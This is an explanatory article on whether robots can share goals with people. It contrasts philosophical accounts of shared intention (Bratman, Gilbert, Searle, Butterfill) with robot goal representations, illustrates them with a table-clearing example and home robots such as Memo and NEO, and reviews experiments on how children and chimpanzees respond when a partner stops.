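# Whether robots can share goals with people, and how shared intention differs from formal goal representations

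## Goals, intentions and service robots

Whether robots can share goals with people is a question for robotics, psychology and the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. Engineers often say that a person and a robot share a goal when both work toward the same result. Philosophers and psychologists usually also require that the two expect things of each other, that their plans fit together and, often, that neither may drop out without notice. The difference matters in practice because people leave many things unsaid to a partner that they would spell out to a tool.

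Suppose Ana has had friends to dinner and asks her home robot to help her clear the table. They start carrying plates to the kitchen. Halfway through, Ana remembers that one guest is still on the way, so she leaves a plate out for him without saying so. The robot then comes back for its next load. What happens to the plate depends on what the robot stores and computes. Whether Ana has any right to be annoyed if it ends up in the dishwasher is a separate question, which depends on what intention, if any, she and the robot shared.

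### Goals and intentions

A goal is an outcome to which an action is directed. When Ana sets a table, her goal is a certain condition of the table, which exists outside her head. People also use "goal" for the state inside her that keeps her working toward that outcome and makes her go back when she has missed a fork. It is clearer to use "goal" only for the outcome and to call the inner state a representation of the goal. In a robot, the representation may be a goal condition (a formal statement of which states of the world count as success) or a reward that scores how well things are going.

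A robot's representation of an outcome can differ from the outcome a person wants. Suppose the robot's stored condition amounts to "no dishes on the table", while Ana wanted a table fit for the rest of the evening. The two descriptions lead to the same action for every plate but one. Someone who watched the pair carry dishes for ten minutes could not have told that the descriptions differed.

An intention is a settled plan to act. It is narrower than a wish, since Ana can want sunshine tomorrow but cannot intend it, because nothing she does will bring it about. An intention is also firmer than an inclination. Ana may want to clear up and also want to stay sitting with her friends, but she intends neither while she is still weighing the two. Once she settles on clearing up, the intention guides further planning (stack the plates first, leave the glasses for last) and rules out conflicting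 plans, such as opening another bottle. When she decides to spare the plate, she has a new intention that excludes part of what she intended a minute earlier, even though nothing in the room has changed.

Some robots behave as if they had intentions. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*, one humanoid hung up laundry and folded clothes, broke off to collect a package at the door, and then went back to the laundry. A person who did that would have kept an intention through an interruption. The performance alone doesn't show whether the robot kept something that deserves the same name or had a list of tasks and a marker for the current one.

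### Acting side by side and acting together

Joint action is two or more agents coordinating what they do to bring about one outcome together. In *Joint Action* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Natalie Sebanz illustrate the importance of "together" with the example of two women, Ayesha and Beatrice, who carry a two-handled picnic basket between them. They argue that this is not an intentional joint carrying just because each woman intends to carry the basket, since each could have that intention while planning to carry it alone.

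People can likewise clear a table with or without a shared intention. Suppose Ana's brother is in the room instead of the robot, and each of them has privately resolved to clear the table alone. They collide in the kitchen doorway and reach for the same bowl, and each sees the plates the other removes as a stroke of luck or a nuisance. Now suppose they clear the table together. He scrapes and stacks because she is carrying, she waits at the door while he comes through, and if he wandered off to watch television, she would probably ask what had happened to him. The table ends up cleared in both cases, so the result alone doesn't show whether they shared an intention.

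Researchers have long disagreed about what makes the second version different. Proposed answers include a special attitude, a group that is itself the subject of the intention, a way of reasoning as a team, mutual commitments, and ordinary individual intentions that interlock. Much of the dispute is about what each party has to know or expect. Butterfill and Sebanz give a variant in which it would be good if both women lifted the basket and disastrous if either lifted it alone. Ayesha then seems to have no reason to lift unless she can predict that Beatrice will lift too.

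Expectations of that kind can stack up, and the full stack has a name. Something is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If Ana calls across the table "leave that one, he's still coming", the late guest is common knowledge between her and her brother. Suppose instead that her brother had overheard her on the phone and she hadn't noticed. Both of them know about the guest, but she doesn't know that he knows, so she may still hurry to rescue a plate that he had no thought of taking. With the robot and the silent Ana the stack lacks even its bottom layer, unless the robot has some means of working out from what she does that the plate is to stay. (Not every account of acting together demands common knowledge.)

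"Share" can mean two things here. Siblings share a parent in the sense that both are related to one person, and they share genes in the sense that each has their own set and the two sets match. Butterfill and Sebanz point out that few researchers think people share intentions in the first sense, and that on almost any account the second is not sufficient for joint action. Ana and her robot can both be related to one outcome, since there is only one table, but their representations of it can at best match. If an engineer copied Ana's representation into the robot perfectly, including the guest, the plate would be safe, but the two might still be clearing the table side by side rather than together, like the brother and sister in the doorway.

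### What counts as a service robot

The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary standard (ISO 2021) defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". A robot is a programmed mechanism with motors that moves itself or other things with "a degree of autonomy". Autonomy means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. It can range from partial to full, according to the *service robots* page of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The intentions behind these "intended tasks" are presumably those of whoever designed or instructed the machine, so the standard can define a robot without taking a view on whether robots have intentions.

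Under the standard, a cart that follows a marked path through a warehouse and an arm that somebody steers from a distance are "robotic devices", not robots. The 2012 edition also excluded industrial automation from service robotics, but IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) notes that the 2021 edition dropped that clause. IFR still classifies service robots by application, which is close to the ordinary sense of a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, for example in homes, hospitals or shops. It also separates professional robots, which need a trained operator, from consumer robots, which anyone can set up and run safely. Ana's would be a consumer robot.

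Most service robots sold today would be no use to her at the table. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household use. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, and most humanoid applications are still specialized and often need a human operator. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry, so they are more useful for proportions than for totals.

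Robots that handle household objects are only now leaving the laboratory. The American company Sunday placed its wheeled robot Memo in 20 homes in the autumn of 2026. According to 周's *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026), the company reported that Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions, with no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. The company produced these figures itself, using households on its waiting list, and folding suits a robot because the owner can leave the room. An earlier version of Memo's software also cleared a dinner table and loaded a dishwasher in demonstrations, but laundry is the first skill that Sunday counts as fully reliable, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026).

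NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, does basic chores by itself. For anything it has not yet learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers it through a virtual-reality headset. Light rings at the sides of its head change colour to show that a person is in control. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* gives the company's own example of such a job, getting the house ready for dinner guests. Ana's partner at the table might therefore be a program for ten minutes and then a human operator several time zones away. The operator can certainly have intentions, and could share some with her. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* calls NEO in this mode a "very high-tech puppet", which seems fair. What NEO does under remote control should not count as evidence about what robots can share.

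### From an instruction to a movement

*Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots* (Walker, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical way for a robot to handle a request such as "Grab a fruit from the kitchen." An interface first translates the sentence into a goal in the planner's notation. If the request is incomplete or ambiguous, the system should ask the user about it rather than discard it. The planner then works out a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal, using a model of the robot's available actions and their effects, along with stored information about the layout of the home and the objects in it. Separate skills for navigating, looking and grasping carry out the steps, and camera observations update the stored information. If a step fails, the robot may try to infer why, or propose a different goal.

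Human action seems to have a similar structure. Butterfill and Sebanz report that psychologists widely assume that reaching for a tennis ball involves a hierarchy of plans: the outcome at the top, then the type of grip, then how far to open the hand, the path of the arm and the force. There is also considerable evidence that people acting with a partner represent the partner's task in some of the ways they represent their own. The classical planner as just described can work without representing a person's task, treating her only as a source of instructions and, if she is in the way, as an obstacle.

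This arrangement doesn't detect the problem with Ana's plate. No action has failed, no command is ambiguous, and she hasn't interrupted, though Walker and colleagues want a robot to be ready at every moment for a user who does. Under the stored condition, a plate on the table is work that remains. Ana may have trouble reading the robot's intentions, too. People read each other's broad intentions well, but Walker and colleagues say they generally can't discern a robot's. Ana may not see that the plate is next until the arm is already moving. Their claim comes from a position paper and rests more on the writers' experience with robots in offices and homes than on measurement, but it fits this case.

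Newer home robots rely more on trained models. According to News Anyway, Memo's model learned basic skills from people wearing gloves with sensors, then improved on its mistakes through practice on a fleet of robots in the company's buildings. Such a system may not contain a single line stating when the table counts as clear. The robot may still work toward the right outcome reliably, but an engineer who wanted to know exactly what that outcome was might have to test it with odd cases, such as a single plate on an otherwise bare table.

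### Three questions

Asking whether Ana and the robot share a goal combines three questions, and evidence about one may be of little help in answering the others.

What sharing a goal requires is primarily a question for conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose a definition and test it against cases like the basket, but experiments matter too. Children start to coordinate intentionally with other children, without an adult's guidance, towards the end of their second year. If a definition requires thoughts about other people's thoughts that children of that age don't have, then either toddlers never really act together or the definition is too demanding. Experiments can't decide between these conclusions, but they show what we would have to give up by accepting either one.

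Formal models give the most exact account of what goals and intentions robots have, because they specify what a machine stores and what follows from it, including what it must do when a teammate gives up. Built systems then show whether the design works in a real setting such as a kitchen. A manufacturer's video is weak evidence of a robot's goals or intentions, since it rarely shows what the machine stores or, as with NEO, whether a person is controlling it.

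Evidence about the goals and intentions people attribute to robots comes from experiments with robot partners, measurements of trust, and records of use, including accidents. It needs careful reading, because relying on something is not the same as trusting it. Ana relies on a shelf to hold her plates without supposing that the shelf owes her anything, whereas she may trust her brother to do what he said he would. Her silence about the late guest could come from either attitude toward the robot, or from neither, if she was tired and didn't think. Her answers to a questionnaire the next morning might not match what her behaviour suggested. Even if she sincerely said that she and the robot had been a team, that would be evidence of how she saw the robot and would not establish that it shared a goal with her.

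## What philosophers say it takes to share an intention or a goal

When someone asks Ben what he is doing this afternoon, he nods towards Celia and says, "We're going shopping." The philosopher Margaret Gilbert observes in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) that Ben might well be irritated if the other person restated this as "you intend to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping". He meant that *they* intend to go, and a shared intention is whatever he was describing. His sentence is puzzling because it attributes one intention to two people, and intentions seem to belong to individual minds.

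People's movements alone don't show what they intend. The philosopher John Searle imagines people scattered around a park who each independently run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagines a ballet company in the park whose choreography has the dancers run to the shelter with exactly the same movements. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in what the individuals intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes, since everything else is the same.

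Searle, Gilbert and Michael Bratman disagree about what the difference is. Stephen Butterfill thinks some joint action needs only a shared goal, which is less demanding than a shared intention.

### Individual intentions that interlock

In a 1993 paper, Bratman lists three functions of shared intentions: they coordinate people's actions, coordinate their planning, and provide a framework for bargaining. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, illustrates these with two people who share an intention to cook dinner. They prepare the ingredients in the right order, each brings things that go with what the other brings, and if they argue over the menu, they assume they will still be cooking it together. Bratman then looks for a set of ordinary attitudes in the two people that would serve all three functions. If he finds one, he thinks there is reason to say that the shared intention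 is that set.

Applied to clearing a table, his proposal is that two people share an intention to do it if:

1. each of them intends that the two of them clear the table;
2. each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and in accordance with them and with sub-plans that mesh;
3. the first two conditions are common knowledge between them.

The first condition is not enough on its own. Butterfill's lecture handout on joint action describes a case of Bratman's in which two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to do it by forcing the other into the boot of his car at gunpoint. The gunman intends that they both go, but he fails the second condition because he doesn't intend his victim's intention to play any part in getting them there.

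The second condition also deals with clashing plans. Suppose two people each intend that they paint their house together, but one intends to paint it yellow and the other blue. If neither will give way, they don't share an intention to paint it, even if each knows what the other intends. Sub-plans mesh when they can all be carried out together. They needn't be alike (one person can scrape while the other paints), and they needn't mesh yet, because the condition only requires each person to intend that they mesh. When Ana silently decides to leave a plate for her late guest, her plan doesn't mesh with her brother's plan to take everything. The two can still share an intention if both intend to clear the table through plans that fit together, which gives each a reason to settle what to do with the plate once it comes up.

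Bratman includes common knowledge because people who share an intention normally plan together how to carry it out. To do this, they need to be able to think of the shared intention as openly known among them.

Bratman's account is appealing because it is economical. He holds that people who can plan and who know enough about each other's minds need nothing fundamentally new to act together on a small scale. Critics have doubted whether the first condition is so ordinary. Searle objects that no football player can have executing a pass play as the whole content of his intention, because nobody can execute a pass play alone. David Velleman argues that to intend something is to settle it, and Ana can't settle what she and her brother will do while his part is up to him. Bratman replies that a person can intend more than her own actions, provided the two people's intentions depend on each other.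 Each intention must continue only if the other does, and each person must know whether the other still has the intention and adjust accordingly. Ana can then reasonably treat the matter as settled, since her brother will keep intending that they clear the table for as long as she does.

Other critics find the account circular, because an intention "that we clear the table" seems to presuppose the acting together that Bratman set out to explain. Ludwig's analysis of plural sentences suggests a way out. On its collective reading, "we sang the national anthem" means that there was one singing, and that each of us and nobody else was an agent of it. This doesn't imply that anyone meant to sing together. Strangers can likewise block an aeroplane aisle together without thinking of one another. So Ana can intend that she and her brother be the agents of one clearing-up, and the connection between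 her intention and his can make the intention shared.

Bratman first offered his conditions as both necessary and sufficient for shared intention. By 1997, according to Butterfill, he claimed only that they are sufficient, and allowed that people might also share an intention through other arrangements of attitudes. A critic of the later version has to describe two people who meet all the conditions but don't share an intention.

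### Commitments that nobody can cancel alone

Gilbert thinks Bratman's conditions leave out what the parties owe each other. In her main example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops when Queenie slows down. Rom asks her, with mild rebuke, to hurry up, and she says "Sorry!" and walks faster. Later she stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is taken aback, and he thinks she can't just decide that. If he had to explain why not, he would say that they are on their way to the shops, which Gilbert considers a complete explanation.

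She draws two tests from the story for any account of shared intention. One, the concurrence criterion, is that unless the parties have some special background understanding, none of them can change, cancel or withdraw from the shared intention without the others' agreement. Queenie can stop walking, but her decision alone can't make stopping faultless.

Personal intentions fail this test, and Gilbert argues that combining them doesn't help. Anyone can drop or alter a personal intention by changing her mind. If Queenie's intention that they go shopping were part of the shared intention, she would end the shared intention by dropping her own, and there would be nothing left for her to violate. Rom could beg her to go on, or point out what he would lose, but he would have no grounds for thinking that she wasn't in a position to stop.

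The obligation criterion is that each party owes it to the others to act as the shared intention requires. For Gilbert, owing an action means more than having a good reason to do it. If Queenie owes Rom her brisk walking, he has the standing to demand it and to rebuke her if she fails to do it. A gunman who says "Hand over your money!" may get the money, but he has no such standing. Having the standing doesn't always justify using it. If a rebuke would cause Queenie a grave physical crisis, Rom should keep quiet, though he would still have the standing to rebuke her. A personal intention doesn't involve this kind of obligation, so Ana may intend to take a walk tomorrow without owing it to anyone.

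Gilbert's remaining test, the disjunction criterion, is that people can share an intention even though none of them has a matching personal intention. In her example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each privately decides to go only halfway. Before either has told the other, they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go. Olive answers that they intend to hike to the top, and Gilbert thinks Olive can later insist, without inconsistency, that this was their intention. Gilbert also argues against Bratman from his own point that a binding agreement doesn't guarantee that the people who make it intend to act on it. She thinks an agreement is enough for a shared intention. If Gina says "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and Harry says "Sure", Gina can at once tell a third person that they intend to go. Since people can make an agreement without personally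 intending to act on it, they can also share an intention without the matching personal ones.

The hill is probably the weakest of these cases, since Olive's answer could be read as a report of what the pair had agreed to do, which neither of them intended by then. It is also the least damaging to Bratman's account, because at most it shows that personal intentions aren't necessary, and he had stopped claiming that they were. The shopping trip is a more serious problem because it suggests that personal intentions aren't sufficient.

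Gilbert's own account is that people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do it. A person who decides something commits herself, in the sense that she now has sufficient reason to act on the decision until she changes her mind. A joint commitment is one that two or more people impose on all of them together. It comes about when each openly expresses readiness to commit them all and these expressions are common knowledge. No formal agreement is necessary. It is enough, for example, that Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. People intend something "as a body" when they act, as far as several people can, like a single agent with that intention, and Gilbert doesn't suppose that this creates a group mind.

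The account therefore satisfies all three tests. It includes no personal intentions, so a shared intention can exist without them. Because the parties made the commitment together, they can only undo it together. And because they have jointly laid claim to what each of them will do ("put their dibs" on it, in Gilbert's phrase), each can demand the others' actions as a part-owner of those actions.

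Awkwardly for Ana, this means that if she and her brother are jointly committed to clearing the table, she needs his agreement to spare a plate, because sparing it changes a detail of what they are doing. Strictly, if he hasn't agreed and carries the plate off, she has no standing to rebuke him, and he may have a small complaint about her. She could perhaps appeal to a background understanding, of the sort Gilbert allows, that in her own home she decides which plates stay.

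Bratman accepts that people who share an intention often have obligations to each other, but he denies that these obligations are part of the shared intention itself. Gilbert discusses three of his cases. In the first, two singers value their duets, but each has publicly reserved the right to change her mind, so they seem to share an intention without being obligated. Gilbert replies that they have a side-agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. In the second, one man agrees to play tennis because the other threatens to blow up his house. Bratman says the man who made the threat isn't entitled to have his opponent turn up. Gilbert thinks they do share an intention and the victim does owe him the game, although the victim may be right to stay at home and the other man would be wrong to rebuke him for it. The third case is a shared intention to do something evil, which Bratman thinks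 can't create an obligation to go through with it. Gilbert thinks the partners do owe it to each other to do their parts, in a sense of owing that is separate from moral requirement, even though neither of them ought to do so.

Where obligations do exist, Bratman traces them to other sources, such as a promise. One party may also have led the other to rely on her, in which case a moral principle applies, like the one T. M. Scanlon uses to explain why breaking promises is wrong. Gilbert answers that expectations and reliance come after the shared intention, whereas Rom bases the complaint on the intention itself. She adds that a moral principle could show that Queenie ought to keep walking without showing that Rom has a right to her walking.

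The dispute is about whether people who intend something together always owe each other something, in a sense that isn't moral. Gilbert's case that they do rests on what seems natural to say about Rom. Her reply about the singers makes it hard to see what could count against her view, since she can answer any example of a pair without obligations by saying that they must have waived them. *Intuitions about joint commitment* put controlled scenarios to people with no training in the debate. Their answers suggested some conceptual link between commitment and joint action, but gave no evidence that commitment is essential to joint action, at least from the agents' own perspective. The study doesn't refute Gilbert, because it asked about acting together and her paper is about intentions for the future, but it does make appeals to what everybody would say about Rom look less secure.

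Gilbert also argues, without relying on obligations, that a joint commitment would do the three jobs on Bratman's list better than a set of personal intentions because it is more stable. She may be right, but a less stable arrangement can still do those jobs. And since Bratman came to allow more than one way of sharing an intention, he could accept joint commitment as one of them.

### An attitude in the first person plural

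Searle agrees with Gilbert that personal intentions don't add up to a shared one, but he places the missing element in each person's mind. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) holds that intentions of the form "we intend to do such-and-such" are primitive, meaning that they can't be analysed into intentions of the form "I intend". Philosophers call these we-intentions. A we-intention belongs to an individual, so if Ana and her brother both we-intend to clear the table, each has a separate we-intention.

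Searle's example, as Tieffenbach (2013) retells it, concerns business-school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each believes that the best way for them to help humanity is to pursue their own selfish interests, and each intends to do so. Searle was arguing against an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, on which, roughly, a person we-intends something if she intends to do her part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they all believe this. The graduates can meet these conditions, since each may know what the others learned and what they intend, yet they go their separate ways and do nothing together. Searle contrasts them with graduates who make a pact to help humanity together by each pursuing his own interest. They might then act just as selfishly as the first group, but they have a collective intention. Searle concludes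 that no set of individual intentions and beliefs would amount to the collective intention that the pact creates.

The case is a good objection to Tuomela and Miller's account, but less clearly to Bratman's, which he published three years later. Without the pact, no graduate intends that *they* help humanity through one another's intentions and meshing plans. Bratman can therefore distinguish the two groups without positing a primitive attitude, and Gilbert can distinguish them by saying that the pact created a joint commitment.

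Ludwig sets out two constraints that Searle places on any account of shared intention. First, the account can't rely on a group mind, because society consists of individuals and all consciousness is in individual brains. Second, what a person intends can't depend on whether she is right about her surroundings, so Ana could have a we-intention to clear the table with her brother even if he had left without her knowing.

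Searle uses the example of two cooks making a hollandaise sauce to explain how a we-intention leads each person to act. Smith pours while Jones stirs. If Jones intends only to stir, or to get the sauce mixed by stirring, he may just be taking advantage of the fact that Smith happens to be pouring. But if he has only a collective intention that the sauce get mixed, it is unclear why he would move his own arm. Searle's solution is a single intention with a collective end and an individual means. Jones intends that they mix the sauce by means of his stirring. Likewise, a football player blocks an opponent *as part of* the team's pass play. For Searle, an intention is collective because of the kind of intention it is, while its content is much the same as it would be for a person acting alone.

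Ludwig doubts that there are two kinds of intention. If you are pushing a car and somebody comes to help, you come to believe that he means to push it with you, and you now intend to push it with him. It's hard to believe that you have switched to a different type of mental state. Ludwig also notes that languages seem to have only one verb, "intend", for both. He would rather put the difference in the content, so that a person acting with others has an ordinary intention about what they will do together.

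Ludwig's most vivid objection to Searle is a story about Jules, Jim and Jill, inmates of three widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has assigned him or her a part in a mission to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners who must remain unknown. They escape, plant explosives at different points on the bridge on the same day without ever meeting, and by coincidence set them off at about the same time. Each has the intention that Searle describes, and the three do destroy the bridge, but they don't intentionally do it together. Ludwig doesn't think his objections are decisive, and suspects that some may rest on misunderstanding. Still, the case makes it hard to hold that matching we-intentions are enough for a shared intention. Something has to connect one person's intention with another's, such as the common knowledge that Bratman and Gilbert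 both require.

### Sharing only a goal

Butterfill's objection to Bratman starts from claims about child development. Several psychologists hold that children first engage in joint action around their first birthday, and that tidying up toys or bouncing a ball on a trampoline with someone helps them develop an understanding of minds. Some of these psychologists also define joint action in Bratman's terms. Butterfill argues that this definition is inconsistent with their claims about children.

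Bratman's second condition requires each party to have intentions about the other's intentions. A child would therefore need some grasp of what an intention is and how it constrains a plan. For example, someone who intends to visit an aunt and buy shoes in one evening has to limit the time she spends on each. A child who understands this already has much of the understanding that joint action was supposed to give her. The objection doesn't depend on the exact age at which children develop this understanding.

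Since Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, toddlers might share intentions in some simpler way. Butterfill grants that this is possible in a limited range of cases. Colleagues who regularly meet for lunch at the same place and time can coordinate their plans by naming a date, without intending anything about each other's intentions. But people with a new aim or an unfamiliar partner can't rely on habit, and children's joint actions often involve one or the other. He concludes that three claims can't all be true: that joint action fosters an understanding of minds, that all joint action involves shared intention, and that shared intention coordinates people's plans. He rejects the second, though Bratman's account can still be right about adults who paint a house together. One could instead reject the first and say that what toddlers do isn't really joint action, but he finds no argument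 for this among those who assume it.

Butterfill builds up to a simpler kind of joint action from cases that aren't joint action. Some ants build traps for large insects and sting them to death. Each ant's behaviour is organised around the same outcome, which is a common effect of what they all do. People can also act this way by accident. For example, Thomas pulls one end of a boat towards the sea without realising that Illaria is pushing the other end and that it wouldn't move without her. Butterfill calls any such case a plural activity. People need something to coordinate them if they are to carry out a plural activity reliably, and he defines a shared goal as whatever coordinates their goal-directed actions around the outcome.

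His example of such coordination is two men, Amin and Bertram, getting a large barrel into a boat. Amin would handle the barrel quite differently alone, so it matters what he expects of Bertram. In Butterfill's account, two agents share a goal if:

- there is one goal to which each agent's actions are, or will be, directed;
- each can identify the other in a way that doesn't depend on knowing about that goal or the actions directed to it;
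- each expects, on balance, that the other will act towards the goal;
- each expects, on balance, that the goal will come about as a common effect of both their actions.

The second condition addresses cases like that of Mia and Sobani, who are in a crowded room. Each intends to move a table and expects exactly one other person to intend the same, but neither can tell who that person is, so their expectations would do little to help them coordinate.

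These conditions require much less understanding than Bratman's. An agent has to represent the other's *action* as directed to an outcome, which Butterfill thinks is possible without any idea of what an intention is. The expectations needn't be knowledge, or even beliefs, as long as they guide action rationally. Common knowledge isn't required, and two agents can share a goal without knowing that they do. A shared goal coordinates only actions, whereas a shared intention also coordinates planning and gives people a framework for bargaining. Two people painting a house need that planning, though two people lifting a two-handled basket probably don't.

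The four conditions are not necessary either, so two agents who fail one of them may still share a goal. Butterfill defines a shared goal by its function, and the conditions describe one arrangement of goals and expectations that can serve that function. Other arrangements might serve it too, and he says that identifying the partner may not always be involved.

Even when all four conditions hold, the agents may not be acting jointly. Suppose two children, Hendrik and Arch, are told to tidy the toys away, and Hendrik threatens Arch until Arch does all the tidying. Hendrik's threat is an action directed to the goal, and each can have the right expectations of the other, but Hendrik's control over Arch organises Arch's movements. Ella and Cohen, who have to wipe a table clean, also meet the conditions. Each is desperate to do it alone but expects to fail, and each spends the time sabotaging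 the other's efforts. In both cases, the agents have the required goals and expectations, but these don't coordinate their actions. Butterfill counts actions as joint when a shared goal drives them, which requires the agents to act rationally on their expectations and thereby coordinate in a way that would normally help to bring the goal about. He rules out joint action where one party outright coerces the other, whereas Gilbert thinks that people can share an intention under threat.

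Butterfill's account allows milder kinds of domination. If two drivers approach each other in a narrow street, each with the goal of avoiding a collision and the matching expectations, their avoiding it can be a joint action. It is still a joint action if one driver accelerates as a bluff, ready to brake, and so makes the other brake hard. Butterfill admits that this may sound wrong, and that even passing someone in a corridor might count. He accepts these results because he sees no sharp line between such minor cases and more substantial ones, and because he thinks a more complicated account wouldn't help explain how children develop.

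The drivers' example also shows that we have to describe a goal correctly to tell whether people share it. If each driver wanted only to avoid hitting the other's car, their actions would have two different goals. Similarly, once Ana has decided to leave the plate, a bare table is no longer the goal of her actions, though it is still the goal of her brother's. But both are still acting to get the rest of the dishes into the kitchen, and they can share that goal while unknowingly disagreeing about one plate.

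### The accounts applied to Ana's table

In the table below, Ana's partner could be anyone who might clear up with her. Bratman's and Butterfill's conditions are only sufficient, so a partner who doesn't meet them might still share an intention or a goal with her in some other way. Gilbert's conditions are meant to be both necessary and sufficient.

| Account | What Ana needs | What her partner needs | What has to hold between them |
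|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman: shared intention | An intention that the two of them clear the table, by way of both their intentions and sub-plans that mesh, including her plan for the late guest's plate | The same intention, including an intention that the partner's own sub-plans mesh with Ana's | Common knowledge of both intentions |
| Gilbert: shared intention | Openly expressed readiness to commit them both to clearing the table; from then on, she owes her partner her part and needs the partner's agreement to change the plan or stop | The same readiness, and the same debt to Ana | Common knowledge that both have expressed readiness; neither needs a matching personal intention |
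| Searle: we-intention | A we-intention to clear the table, with her own carrying as the means | A separate we-intention to clear the table, with the partner's own carrying as the means | No actual match, since either could have a we-intention while mistaken about the other |
| Butterfill: shared goal | Actions directed to getting the dishes into the kitchen, a way of identifying her partner, and expectations that the partner will act towards the same outcome and that it will result from both their efforts | Actions directed to the same outcome, a way of identifying Ana, and the same expectations about her | One goal under the same description; for joint action, also no coercion or sabotage that stops the shared goal from coordinating them |

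## Experiments on how children, apes and adults act together

Philosophers test their accounts against imagined cases, such as Queenie announcing on the way to the shops that she isn't going any further. Psychologists can stage a similar case by having one partner in a joint task stop on purpose and recording what the other does.

Much of this work bears on the shared intentionality hypothesis about what sets human thinking apart, which Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) put forward in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. They proposed that only humans have evolved to take part in activities with shared goals and coordinated plans, which takes a motivation to share goals and experiences with others as well as an ability to understand them. In their view, language and institutions such as money grew out of that capacity. Tomasello had earlier thought that understanding intentions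 was what set people apart, but apes turned out to understand more than he had thought. When a person tried to pass chimpanzees some food and kept fumbling it, the chimpanzees waited patiently. When the person refused to hand it over, they gestured more and left sooner. They seemed to tell trying from refusing, yet apes don't cooperate in the ways children do.

Tomasello and colleagues use a thermostat as a simple model of having a goal. It has a target temperature, can switch on a heater or cooler, and senses when the room has reached the target. To share a goal, two people must also have goals about each other's goals. Two people who both want a box open, and who each know that the other does, may still be racing to open it. Someone who suggests a trip to the cinema wants her friend to come because he wants to, not because his mother forced him. Much of this account comes from Bratman,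 and what Tomasello and colleagues call a shared goal is closer to his shared intention than to Butterfill's less demanding notion.

Researchers look for signs of shared intention in whether partners can swap roles, help each other with their parts, and try to bring back a partner who has stopped. Someone who pictures the whole activity knows both her own part and her partner's, so she can take over his part or help with it. If she tries to bring him back, she may have thought that he was committed. Infants show some of these signs early. In one experiment, an adult held out a basket so that a child could drop a toy into it. He then reversed their roles by giving the child the basket and keeping the toy. Some children offered him the basket at 12 months and looked at him as if they expected him to take his turn, and more did so at 18 months.

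### When a partner stops

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months with an adult partner. Each of the four tasks needed two people. In one, one person pushed a cylinder up and held it there while a partner on the other side took a toy out of it. In another, a long tube with a toy inside opened only if one person pulled at each end. The other two were games with nothing to win: sliding a block down one of two tubes for a partner to catch in a tin can, and bouncing a block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless both partners held it, one on each side.

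Once a child had managed a task twice, the adult stopped partway through each of the next two rounds, for example by letting the cylinder drop or putting his hands on the floor. For 15 seconds he looked at the child but didn't respond to anything the child did. The researchers recorded 249 of these interruptions. Every child tried at least once to get him to continue, by pointing at the apparatus, pushing it towards him or calling out things like "Lift it". The 18-month-olds communicated with him in 60% of the interruptions and the 24-month-olds in 64%. The older children used words in half of the interruptions, the younger ones in about a fifth.

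Three young human-raised chimpanzees did slightly altered versions of the tasks with a caretaker they knew well. The researchers used food as the reward because toys hadn't motivated the chimpanzees. They mostly succeeded when there was food to get. None would play the trampoline game, and the two that caught objects from the tubes used their hands, never the can. The table shows what the children and chimpanzees did for most of each interruption.

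| Main behaviour | 18-month-olds | 24-month-olds | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22% | 38% | 0 of 22 interruptions |
| Waited in position | 26% | 22% | 3 of 22 |
| Tried to do the task alone | 29% | 22% | 11 of 22 |
| Left, or played with the apparatus | 23% | 17% | 8 of 22 |

Warneken and colleagues write that children who only wanted the toy would at least have begun by trying to get it alone, and that this didn't happen. That claim is too strong, because in their own data solo attempts were the main behaviour in about a quarter of the interruptions, and the 18-month-olds tried alone slightly more often than they tried to re-engage the adult. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that after getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put it back in, apparently to start again. This is better evidence that the children cared about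 doing the tasks together.

Three chimpanzees are a small sample. The researchers couldn't reliably tell where the animals were looking, so they would have missed a glance meant as a request. These particular games may also have bored the chimpanzees. But the chimpanzees did know how to ask a person for help, because in other studies the same three animals handed people containers that they couldn't open themselves.

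Warneken and colleagues consider the possibility that the children saw the adult as a "social tool" that needed restarting, and may have wanted him back without thinking of him as a partner. They can't fully rule this out, but they point out that even then the children must have understood that each role depended on the other. If Ana's robot froze in the kitchen doorway with a plate in its gripper, she would probably say "come on" or nudge it. That would show that she knew the robot had a part to play, but it wouldn't show that she thought of it as a partner, since people also rattle a jammed drawer.

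The children's calls also do not favour one philosophical account over another. Bratman could say that a child calls the adult back because she intends that the two of them play, while Gilbert could say that she is holding him to a joint commitment. On Butterfill's account, she might only have expected him to keep acting towards the same outcome.

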